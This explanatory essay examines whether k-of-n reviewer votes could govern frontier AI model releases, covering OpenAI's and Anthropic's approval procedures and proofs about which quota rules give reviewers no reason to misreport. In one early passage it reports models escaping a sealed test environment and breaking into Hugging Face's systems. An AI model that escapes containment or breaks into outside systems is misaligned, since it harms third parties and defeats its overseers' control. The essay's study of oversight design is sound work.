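# Threshold votes on releasing frontier AI models, and whether reviewers gain by misreporting their views

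## Who approves a frontier model today, and what a k-of-n vote would change

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models at great expense and sell access to them. The strongest models could help an attacker do serious damage, so each company needs a way to decide whether a new one is safe enough to release.

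One way to decide whether to release a frontier model is a threshold vote, in which a panel of n reviewers examines the model and the company may release it only if at least k of them approve. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics to study how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, have established exactly which rules of this kind never reward a voter for misreporting what they want. That result looks useful here because the people best placed to judge a model often hold shares, jobs or contracts that depend on its release. How much protection it would give depends on what counts as a misreport, who makes these decisions now, and which decisions they make.

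### What there is to decide

The word "release" covers at least four decisions. OpenAI faced all of them over one model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026.

Further training was the first to become contentious. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, its models had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for better evidence that the models would behave, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, with new security requirements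 in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

A company's own staff and automated agents use a model before any customer does, so internal use is a separate step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process" among the new precautions for Astra. This process tests the model's behaviour before anyone uses it internally.

OpenAI then released Astra externally on 3 September, but opened its advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. How widely to open access is therefore a separate decision with more than two possible answers.

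The distinction matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a vote on external release alone would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI has also moved toward treating these stages separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. A k-of-n vote could be held at any of these stages. In each case the panel chooses between two outcomes, here called release and hold. Hold means only that the model does not go ahead for now.

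### How OpenAI decides

The fullest public account of OpenAI's procedure is an appendix to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level opens up a new kind of route, and needs safeguards during development as well.

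At OpenAI, review starts with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Its members read a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, a second report on its safeguards. They can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment. If the group itself needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

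All of this is advice to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also act without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so its members cannot hold up a model by declining to finish their review. The board of directors oversees leadership and can reverse its decisions or order a different course.

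A second layer dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected, and each obtained conditions. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), mainly concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can even halt a release, when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend that board's meetings as an observer.

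The committee has used its influence at least a little. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He added that on many other occasions its requests for information had delayed a model in practice, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes the testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour, but notes that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. The testimony is thin evidence about voting, because unopposed requests are little guide to what would happen if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee did not. It is also unclear from Kolter's quoted words whether the members were unanimous.

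The current framework, version 2, dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and is partly out of date. As Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026, it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, and it still describes the committee as part of a single OpenAI board. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, still refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of deployment governance.

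Under the published rules, one person must approve a release, and a board or its committee can block it. The specialists who have studied the model most closely can give their views but don't get a vote.

### How Anthropic decides, and the missing vote counts

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since issued version 3 and revised it, so this description is of the older policy.

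The trust is the unusual part of the design. Anthropic designed it as a body of people who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Their influence on any particular model is indirect, because they choose most of the directors and the directors oversee the executives.

It is hard to find out how many members of these bodies must agree. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks states how many votes the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee needs to reach a decision, or sets a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. The Delaware announcement has neither figure, and version 2 of Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for a vote. Under Delaware corporation law, a board committee by default decides by a majority of the members present at a meeting that a majority of its members attend, unless the corporation's own documents provide otherwise.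 OpenAI's committee may therefore already decide by some kind of threshold. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract that is supposed to give it a right of approval over safety decisions.

### Quotas, vetoes and abstentions

Suppose instead that a company let a panel of seven reviewers (n = 7) decide whether to release a model. Each reviewer submits one of three reports, which are approve, object and abstain. The company releases the model only if the number of approvals, a, is at least the quota, k, which here is 5.

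The rule is anonymous, which in voting theory means that the outcome depends only on how many reviewers made each report, not on who they were, so any five reviewers are enough. Votes can be public under an anonymous rule. OpenAI's present procedure is not anonymous, because the chief executive's yes has an effect that nobody else's has. The United Nations Security Council is a mixed case, because a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes but any one of the five permanent members can defeat it.

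That power to defeat a proposal alone is a veto. No reviewer on the panel of seven has one, because five approvals are enough to release the model. Blocking it takes three reviewers withholding approval, or n − k + 1 in general. A quota of seven would give every reviewer a veto, while a quota of one would let any reviewer release the model alone. Between those extremes, a reviewer's report affects the outcome only in certain situations, and a reviewer in one of them is called pivotal. With a quota of five, a reviewer is pivotal when exactly four of the other six approve. If three or fewer of the others approve, the model is held whatever the reviewer reports, and if five or more approve, it is released regardless.

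In the theory, a reviewer who abstains is indifferent to whether the model is released. Real reviewers abstain for other reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a feeling that they have not seen enough evidence. The ballot doesn't show the reason, so a rule must treat all these abstentions alike. How it counts them depends on wording that can seem trivial. "Release needs five approvals", "release unless three object" and "release needs five-sevenths of the votes cast" are the same rule when all seven reviewers take a side, but they can give different results when some abstain.

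| Approve | Object | Abstain | Five approvals needed | Release unless three object | Five-sevenths of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | release | release | release |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | hold | hold | hold |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | hold | release | release |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | hold | release | hold |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | hold | release | no result |

The bottom row shows why a rule needs a default, the outcome when every reviewer abstains. A rule that requires five approvals to release a model holds it by default, while one that requires three objections to block release lets it go ahead. A rule based on the share of votes cast has no default unless someone adds one. This choice matters for a dangerous model because it determines what happens when the panel has no view. The panel of seven used from here on needs five approvals, so an abstention has the same effect as an objection.

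Such a panel would change OpenAI's published procedure in two ways. The chief executive could no longer release a model against the advice of every specialist, because three of them could hold it. Under a quota of approvals, the panel would also hold a model by failing to vote, whereas today the Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release by failing to act. A company worried about delay could fairly object that three reviewers who are slow, or who want a concession, would have the same power as three who have found a serious fault.

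### What reviewers may stand to gain

A panel also spreads the decision over more people, each with their own interests. A private stake is anything a reviewer gains or loses from a release apart from the release's effect on the public. The existing bodies have many examples of private stakes that don't require anyone to be corrupt.

Employment is the most obvious conflict of interest. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the company whose product they assess. They serve one-year terms, and the leadership they advise can remove them at any time. They may also own shares, which can rise in value after a successful release.

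Before September 2026, every member of the OpenAI nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general had anticipated the problem of overlapping roles and required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit board within a year. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced his appointment to the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) does not mention a seat on the company's board in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, so his appointment may well meet the requirement.

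Other directors have commercial ties. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY had joined OpenAI's boards, and that the company could go public in 2027. Not For Private Gain adds that both men's companies are OpenAI customers, prominent enough to be featured on its website. A customer might want a better model sooner, but it might equally want a supplier that does not cause a disaster, so it is unclear whether these ties would favor release or caution. The campaign offers no evidence that either director has let the relationship affect a safety decision.

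If a company chose and paid outside auditors to sit on such a panel, they would have a reason to keep the company happy, a problem familiar from accounting. Reviewers can also have reasons to oppose release. One with an interest in a rival laboratory gains when a competitor's model is withheld, and one who fears public blame may find it safer to object to everything.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general address conflicts of interest by requiring the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. Delaware's announcement expressly rules out considering stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's trust instead keeps its trustees from holding stock. A voting rule does neither, and no one can tell from a tally of five approvals and two objections whether a shareholding influenced any of the votes.

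### A false report, or a vote against one's own judgement

Suppose one member of the seven-person panel owns shares in the company. After reading the test results, the reviewer believes the model is not safe enough to release. But release would make the shares much more valuable, so on balance the reviewer wants the model released and votes to approve it.

Whether that vote was dishonest depends on whether reviewers were asked for a preference or a judgement. A preference is the outcome a reviewer wants, and a judgement is what the reviewer believes about the facts, such as whether the safeguards are good enough. The shareholder's vote adds one approval to the count in either case, but it was truthful only if reviewers were asked for a preference.

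The question of whether reviewers gain by misreporting their views can mean two things. The first is whether a reviewer can ever get an outcome they prefer by reporting a preference other than their true one. Social choice theory has catalogued the rules under which nobody can, which are called non-manipulable, or strategy-proof. The second is whether a reviewer can gain by casting a vote that departs from what they believe about the model's safety. The public presumably cares more about the second, and even under a non-manipulable rule, a shareholder on the panel can keep approving models they believe to be unsafe.

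## When a voting rule gives no reason to misreport

Under a non-manipulable rule, a truthful report is at least as good for the voter as any other report, however the others vote, even if they vote foolishly or out of spite. A reviewer therefore doesn't need to guess how colleagues will vote. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, lists this as one attraction of such rules, since participants gain nothing by spying on each other.

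Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, give the standard formal definition. In slightly simpler notation, take one reviewer and write P for that reviewer's true preference, Q for any other report the reviewer could make, and R for the reports of everyone else. The rule f turns a full set of reports into an outcome, so f(P, R) is the outcome when the reviewer is truthful and f(Q, R) is the outcome when the reviewer is not. The rule is non-manipulable if

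f(P, R) ≽ f(Q, R), judged by P,

for every reviewer and every possible P, Q and R. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as". On a release panel P can be a preference for release, a preference for hold, or indifference, and these match the three reports of approve, object and abstain.

### Why a quota rule passes

Suppose a panel of n reviewers needs k approvals to release a model, and consider one reviewer who wants release. Let m be the number of approvals among the other n − 1. If m is k or more, the panel releases the model whatever this reviewer reports. If m is k − 2 or less, the panel holds the model, because one more approval still leaves the total short of k. A false report gains nothing in either case. In the remaining case, m = k − 1, the panel releases the model only if this reviewer approves, so a truthful vote gets the reviewer the outcome they want.

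A reviewer who wants hold faces the same three cases. When m = k − 1, the outcome is hold only if the reviewer objects. In the other two cases, the reviewer's vote doesn't change the outcome. An indifferent reviewer cannot gain from any report, because both outcomes are equally good. These cases cover every preference and every set of reports by the others, so the rule is non-manipulable. A small table can show the whole argument for the panel of seven with a quota of five.

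| Approvals among the other six | Outcome if the reviewer approves | Outcome if the reviewer objects or abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | hold | hold |
| 4 | release | hold |
| 5 or 6 | release | release |

The proof works because an extra approval can change the outcome only from hold to release. Not every anonymous rule with two outcomes has this property. Suppose a company released a model whenever the number of approvals was odd. On a panel of seven, this rule would respect unanimity, since seven approvals would mean release and none would mean hold. But a reviewer who wants release and knows that exactly one colleague will approve gains by objecting, because a truthful approval would bring the total to two and the model would be held. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) uses such parity rules as an example of a two-option rule that is not strategy-proof. The number of options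 also matters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, anonymity and non-manipulability conflict once voters can rank three or more options in any order.

The proof that reviewers can't gain by misreporting under a quota rule depends only on which of the two outcomes a reviewer prefers, not on why or how strongly they prefer it. It therefore applies both to a reviewer who owns shares and wants an unsafe model released and to a colleague who thinks the model is safe. A larger shareholding makes the first reviewer care more about the result, but it creates no new opportunity to gain from a false report.

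The stake must depend on the outcome, not on the ballot itself. If an employer rewarded reviewers for approving, whether or not the model was released, a reviewer who wanted to hold it would gain by voting to approve whenever their vote couldn't change the outcome. The formal definition compares only outcomes, so it doesn't account for such rewards. Li assumes in a footnote that the rules cover all of the participants' dealings with one another, so nobody can pay a colleague or retaliate against them afterwards.

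### Why an average fails and a median does not

A company might prefer to ask its reviewers for scores, which seem to carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose five reviewers rate a model's risk from 0 to 10, and the company releases the model if the mean is at most 4. For simplicity, suppose each reviewer wants release exactly when their own true score is 4 or lower.

Suppose the true scores are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 7. The mean is 4.2, so the outcome is hold. The reviewer whose true score is 2 wants release. If this reviewer reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 3.8 and the company releases the model. The rule is manipulable because the reviewer gets a preferred outcome by misreporting.

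Other reviewers can misreport too. The one whose true score is 7 could report 10, which would raise the mean to 4.4, and the second reviewer could then report 0 and bring it back down to 3.8. Lowering a score can only help a reviewer who wants release, so reporting 0 is never worse for that reviewer than reporting any other score, including the true one. For the same reason, a reviewer who wants hold does best to report 10. If all five reviewers follow this reasoning, they report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the mean is exactly 4.

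At that point the company is unintentionally running a threshold vote. Each score of 10 adds two points to the mean, so the model is released whenever no more than two of the five reviewers want to hold it, which is a quota of three votes for release. The company also no longer learns how risky each reviewer thinks the model is. If only some reviewers exaggerate, the honest ones lose influence. A reviewer who thinks the risk is 3 and reports 3 lowers the mean less than one who also thinks it is 3 but reports 0.

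Using the median, the middle score when the scores are in order, removes the incentive to misreport. The median of the true scores is 3, so the model is released. The two reviewers who want a hold cannot prevent this by raising their 6 and 7 to 10, because the median stays at 3. The median of five scores is at most 4 exactly when at least three of them are at most 4. The rule is therefore a majority vote that counts any score of 4 or lower as an approval, so the proof for quota rules applies to it. A company could set a stricter standard by using a higher position in the order. With seven reviewers, requiring the fifth-lowest score to be at most 4 is the same as requiring five approvals.

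Members also have no reason to misreport when a group picks a point on a scale by taking the median of their reported favourites, provided each member likes a point less as it moves away from their favourite in either direction. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) credits this result to Moulin (1980).

A median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried reviewers are. Scores of 2, 3, 3, 10 and 10 still lead to release, although two of the five reviewers gave the highest possible risk rating. The mean of those scores is 5.6, so an averaging rule would have held the model back. A company confident of honest scores might prefer averaging for this reason, but averaging gives reviewers an incentive to misreport, especially when the panel is close to the cut-off.

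### Votes that change nothing

In the proof for quota rules, a truthful vote is better than a false one only when the reviewer is pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome. Otherwise the two are equally good. Game theorists call the truthful vote weakly dominant, meaning that a reviewer never does better by voting falsely but doesn't always do worse. A reviewer who expects not to be pivotal therefore doesn't expect to lose anything by voting falsely.

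Suppose all seven reviewers want to hold a model, but each expects the other six to approve its release. Each can then approve without affecting the outcome, perhaps to avoid an argument with the company. If they all do so, the company releases a model that the entire panel wanted to hold. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can get a better result by changing only their own vote, because a single objection would still leave six approvals. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) calls the basic version of this concept "effectively useless" for voting, because almost any outcome is an equilibrium, even one in which all voters choose the candidate they like least.

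Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, regard such equilibria as a serious drawback of strategy-proofness. They propose a stricter standard: telling the truth must be a dominant strategy, and every Nash equilibrium must lead to an acceptable outcome. The median rule fails this standard because no single voter can move the median if everyone reports the same wrong position. A veto rule meets it. In their version, a project goes ahead only if everyone agrees to it, which would mean a quota of seven on the release panel. Unanimous false approval would then not be an equilibrium, because any reviewer who wanted to hold the release could do so by objecting.

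The veto rule passes partly because Saijo and colleagues treat the status quo as always acceptable. Under a quota of seven, seven reviewers who all want release could all object, and none of them could change the result alone. The economists do not count this as a bad equilibrium, because it preserves the status quo. Treating the status quo as acceptable is defensible for a dangerous model if one thinks that wrongly holding it is a much smaller mistake than wrongly releasing it, though a company that has spent heavily on the model would probably disagree.

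A rule with a lower quota can still produce the right outcome despite a few careless votes. Nishizaki (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents*, studies majority votes in which some people settle for any vote that does them no harm, given how the others vote. The outcome is right if the number of such people is less than the size of the larger side minus half the number of voters. With five of seven voters on one side, that difference is 1.5, so one careless voter does not change the outcome.

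The 5-of-7 quota also tolerates some false approvals. If five reviewers want hold and two want release, three of the five would have to approve falsely before the company could release the model. Even then, each of those three would be pivotal and could restore hold by objecting. With a fourth false approval, no single reviewer could restore hold, so the wrong outcome, release, would become an equilibrium.

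When a reviewer's vote won't change the result, small motives can determine how they vote. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* discusses voters with a slight bias towards the truth, who vote honestly unless they strictly gain by doing otherwise. This bias eliminates many of the unreasonable equilibria, including those in which everyone votes for their least preferred candidate. Reviewers who have to sign a written assessment may well have such a bias. But a slight wish to please the company would work against honesty, and an employee on a panel that usually approves by a wide margin might go for years without casting a vote that seemed to affect the result.

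Bolle and Otto (2020), in *Voting Games*, study voters who have incentives to hide their preferences. In most of these games, the only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random is one where everyone votes against their own preference. They also note that if all voters acted as though their own vote were decisive, the true majority would always win. A company could instruct its reviewers to vote this way, but a quota rule does not enforce that instruction.

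### Whether reviewers can see that honesty is safe

Reviewers also have to understand the guarantee to rely on it, and people often fail to recognise that honesty is safe. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes the system that matches American medical graduates with their first jobs. The system is strategy-proof for practical purposes, and its organisers prominently tell applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Even so, 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful list. In an experiment that used the same algorithm with money at stake, 23 percent of the recent participants recruited from the match submitted untruthful lists.

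Auctions provide a cleaner comparison. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. The two are equivalent in theory, and in both the best plan is to bid up to exactly what the object is worth to you. Kagel and colleagues tested both in a laboratory in 1987. According to Li's 2024 article, the price matched what honest bidding would produce in 76 percent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed ones, and a gap remained after 30 rounds of practice.

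Li's 2017 paper explains the difference with obvious strategy-proofness. A truthful strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where it departs from any other strategy, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best. In an ascending auction, a bidder who values an object at $10 and sees a price of $8 can lose nothing by staying in until $10, and gains nothing by leaving now. In a sealed auction, a bid of $10 might lose, while a bid of $11 might win at a low price. The bidder has to compare the two bids against each set of rival bids to see that the higher one is still no better. Li tested three pairs of strategy-proof procedures in the laboratory, with one procedure in each pair also being obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, subjects chose the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof procedure, even after five rounds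 with feedback.

The 5-of-7 vote resembles the sealed auction in this respect. A reviewer who wants release can compare the outcomes in each row of the table above and see that approving never gives a worse result than objecting. Reading only the columns shows that approving can end in hold and objecting can end in release. The vote fails Li's test because the worst outcome of approving honestly is worse for this reviewer than the best outcome of objecting dishonestly.

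Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) show in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* that this is a general problem. Even with only two outcomes, majority voting is not obviously strategy-proof, and unanimity is the only supermajority rule that is. With a quota of seven, a reviewer who wants hold can guarantee it by objecting, and a reviewer who wants release has nothing to lose by approving. A quota of five would not be obviously strategy-proof even if reviewers voted one at a time, because the first reviewer still could not guarantee either outcome.

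It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The closest evidence is a voting experiment in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), where 50 to 80 percent of subjects behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received. They mainly had trouble reasoning about hypothetical events, such as being pivotal. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), reported that the mistake persisted despite experience and hints. But these subjects shared a goal and had to work out what being pivotal implied about the facts. A reviewer who simply wants release has an easier task, because approving is the best choice however the others vote. The ballot also allows only three possible reports, which leaves little room to exaggerate.

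Reviewers may have more trouble trusting the count than understanding the rule. Li's 2017 paper proves that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an organiser can run it by making each participant only promises whose breach that participant could detect. Under a quota of seven, a reviewer who objects and then sees the model released knows that the company has broken the rules. Under a quota of five with secret ballots, the same reviewer cannot tell whether five colleagues approved. Publishing the votes would settle that, but it would also show the company who had objected, which would give employees a reason to approve whenever they expected their vote not to change the outcome.

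## The complete list of anonymous rules that resist misreporting

A company could vary a plain quota, for example by lowering it when several reviewers abstain or making it stricter when somebody objects. Some of these variations would reward a false report and others would not. There are too many to check one at a time, but social choice theorists have found the complete list of anonymous rules that are non-manipulable.

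### When every reviewer must take a side

If a company doesn't let its reviewers abstain, every reviewer who doesn't approve a release objects to it. The outcome under an anonymous rule can then depend only on the number of approvals.

The rule that released a model on an odd number of approvals was manipulable because an extra approval could turn a release into a hold. A non-manipulable rule that releases on some number of approvals must therefore also release on every higher number. Such a rule switches from hold to release at most once as approvals increase, so the company can only choose the number at which it switches.

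On a panel of seven, the switching point can be any quota from 0 to 8. A quota of 0 releases every model, and a quota of 8 releases none, because it requires more approvals than there are reviewers. That makes nine rules, or n + 2 for a panel of n reviewers. Every quota rule is non-manipulable, so the list is complete. Basile and colleagues credit this result to the economist Hervé Moulin, who published it in *The Strategy of Social Choice* (1983).

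The quotas of 0 and 8 resist misreporting only because the reports have no effect on the decision, so no reviewer can gain by changing theirs. A rule therefore needs more than resistance to misreporting to be worth using.

If the company also wanted its rule to treat release and hold alike, the only one of the nine rules left would be majority rule, which for seven reviewers means a quota of four. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, note that with two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, non-manipulable and neutral between the options.

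Dropping anonymity allows many more rules. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, credit the general result for two options to Larsson and Svensson. The company lists the groups of reviewers whose joint approval is enough for release, and no reviewer can gain by misreporting if adding a member to a listed group always gives another listed group. This condition allows a rule that gives one named reviewer a veto. It also allows one person to decide everything, which is why anonymity matters as a separate requirement.

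### What changes when reviewers can abstain

When reviewers can abstain, an anonymous rule depends only on how many approve and how many object. Seven reviewers can produce 36 combinations of these two numbers. A rule assigns release or hold to each combination, so there are 2^36 (about 69 billion) anonymous rules, of which only 256 are non-manipulable.

On a panel of seven with a quota of five, five approvals are enough to release a model and three objections are enough to hold it. When every reviewer takes a side, one of these conditions is always met. But if four approve, one objects and two abstain, neither is met, and the quota alone doesn't determine the outcome.

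Basile and colleagues resolve such cases by moving to another quota. Their extended quota method uses a sequence of different whole numbers between 0 and n + 1, written (k₀, k₁, …, kᵣ), in which the last number is either 0 or n + 1. Starting with k₀, the company does the following at each quota kᵢ:

- If at least kᵢ reviewers approve, it releases the model.
- If at least n + 1 − kᵢ reviewers object, it holds the model.
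- Otherwise it moves on to the next quota.

The panel can't meet both tests at the same quota, because that would take n + 1 votes from n reviewers. The procedure must also end in a decision, so the last quota is either 0 or n + 1. A quota of 0 requires at least zero approvals, which any set of votes satisfies, so the panel releases the model. A quota of n + 1 requires at least zero objections, so the panel holds it. The last quota therefore sets the default decision.

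Basile and colleagues proved that the anonymous, non-manipulable rules are exactly the extended quota methods. They posted the theorem in 2020, and *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 2022. With n reviewers, there are 2^(n+1) such rules, so each additional reviewer doubles the number. If reviewers can't abstain, each additional reviewer adds only one rule.

### Three rules for seven reviewers

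The sequence (5, 8) releases a model only if five reviewers approve, and (5, 0) releases it unless three object. If a vote fails both tests at the quota of five, a final 8 means hold and a final 0 means release.

The sequence (5, 3, 8) has an intermediate step. If the quota of five does not decide the outcome, the company releases the model if at least three reviewers approve and otherwise holds it. Overall, the company releases the model if at least three reviewers approve and fewer than three object.

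| Approve | Object | Abstain | (5, 8) | (5, 0) | (5, 3, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | release | release | release |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | hold | hold | hold |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | hold | release | release |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | hold | release | release |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | hold | hold | hold |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | hold | release | hold |

A company might prefer (5, 3, 8) if it expected conflicts of interest to keep reviewers from voting. Three abstentions make release impossible under (5, 8), but under (5, 3, 8) the four remaining reviewers could still release a model by three votes to one. However, (5, 3, 8) would also let three people release a model while the other four abstained, and three may be too few for a dangerous model.

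### The shortest form of a rule

Different sequences can describe the same rule. Lowering the quota from 5 to 3 makes the release test easier and the hold test harder, but the harder hold test has no effect because it needs five objections, and the company would already have held the model on three. A lower quota can therefore only add cases where the company releases the model. Similarly, a quota higher than the earlier ones can only add cases where the company holds it.

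Some steps are therefore redundant. In (5, 4, 3, 8), the quota of 4 releases a model on four approvals, but the quota of 3 would release it anyway. In (5, 3, 4, 8), a vote that gets as far as the quota of 4 has at most two approvals and at most two objections, so the quota of 4 can never be met. Both sequences reduce to (5, 3, 8).

Once the redundant steps are removed, each new quota is higher or lower than all the earlier ones, and the quotas after the first alternate between above and below it, as in (5, 6, 3, 8). In that sequence, the quota of 6 means that two objections are enough to hold a model when fewer than five reviewers approve. The quota of 3 then means that a model with three or four approvals is released if at most one reviewer objects. Basile and colleagues call a sequence of this shape the proper form. They proved that every rule capable of both outcomes has exactly one proper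 form, and that it is the shortest sequence for that rule.

They give an example with 11 voters and a status quo. Changing the status quo takes at least two votes in favour. If there are only two, three or four, it also requires fewer than seven votes against. The sequences (5, 2, 7, 12) and (5, 2, 9, 12) both describe this rule, and its proper form is (5, 2, 12).

A rule that is easy to state can still require a long sequence of quotas. For a panel of seven, "Release if more reviewers approve than object" becomes (4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8), which uses every quota except 0.

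The proper form also lets us count the rules. Each choice of a default and a set of quotas from 1 to 7 gives exactly one rule, because only one order of the set makes a proper sequence. If the default is hold, the quotas before the final 8, read backward, are the lowest in the set, the highest of the rest, the lowest of what remains, and so on, so the set {3, 5, 6} gives (5, 6, 3, 8). There are 2^7 = 128 sets, including the empty one, and two defaults, so there are 256 rules. The empty set gives the rule that always holds or the rule that always releases, depending on the default.

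With two reviewers, there are six possible combinations of reports, and so 64 anonymous rules. The table below lists the eight that are non-manipulable.

| Sequence | Both approve | One approves, one abstains | They disagree | Both abstain | One objects, one abstains | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3) | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| (2, 3) | release | hold | hold | hold | hold | hold |
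| (2, 1, 3) | release | release | hold | hold | hold | hold |
| (1, 3) | release | release | release | hold | hold | hold |
| (2, 0) | release | release | hold | release | hold | hold |
| (1, 2, 0) | release | release | release | release | hold | hold |
| (1, 0) | release | release | release | release | release | hold |
| (0) | release | release | release | release | release | release |

Except for the middle pair, the rules in the table run from strict to lenient, each allowing release in one more case than the rule above it. Under (1, 3) the company releases a model when the reviewers disagree but holds it when both abstain, and under (2, 0) it does the reverse. Neither rule is stricter than the other, so a company choosing between them has to decide whether it is more worried when reviewers disagree or when both abstain.

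### The rules as staircases

A grid makes it easier to see why these rules work. In *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof*, Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) plot every possible vote with the number of approvals, x, on the horizontal axis and the number of objections, y, on the vertical axis. The grid is a triangle because x + y can't exceed the number of reviewers. This is the grid for (5, 6, 3, 8), with R for release and H for hold.

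| Objections | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 7 | H | | | | | | | |
| 6 | H | H | | | | | | |
| 5 | H | H | H | | | | | |
| 4 | H | H | H | H | | | | |
| 3 | H | H | H | H | H | | | |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | H | R | | |
| 1 | H | H | H | R | R | R | R | |
| 0 | H | H | H | R | R | R | R | R |

An anonymous rule is non-manipulable exactly when release at (x, y) implies release at (x + 1, y) and (x, y − 1), whenever those points are on the grid. This means that replacing an abstention with an approval, or an objection with an abstention, never turns a release into a hold. The border between H and R therefore rises in steps from left to right.

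Any rule that violates this condition is manipulable. Suppose the company releases the model at (x, y) but holds it at (x + 1, y). At (x + 1, y), a reviewer who approves and wants release could get it by abstaining, which would move the vote to (x, y). Suppose instead that the company releases the model at (x, y) but holds it at (x, y − 1). At (x, y), a reviewer who objects and wants the model held could get that result by abstaining, which would move the vote to (x, y − 1).

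Conversely, suppose the rule meets the condition, and take a reviewer who wants release and approves, giving the vote (x, y). Abstaining would move the vote to (x − 1, y), and objecting would move it to (x − 1, y + 1). Steps to the right or down lead from either point to (x, y), so by the condition, release at either point implies release at (x, y), and the truthful vote would have achieved it too. The reverse argument covers a reviewer who wants hold, because hold at a point implies hold one step to the left and one step up. An indifferent reviewer has nothing to gain.

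This proof relies only on changes in which one reviewer switches between voting and abstaining. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, proved that under any rule, anonymous or not, if no reviewer with a preference can gain by abstaining, then no reviewer can gain by voting for the side they oppose. A company checking a draft rule therefore needs to check only whether a reviewer could do better by abstaining than by voting sincerely.

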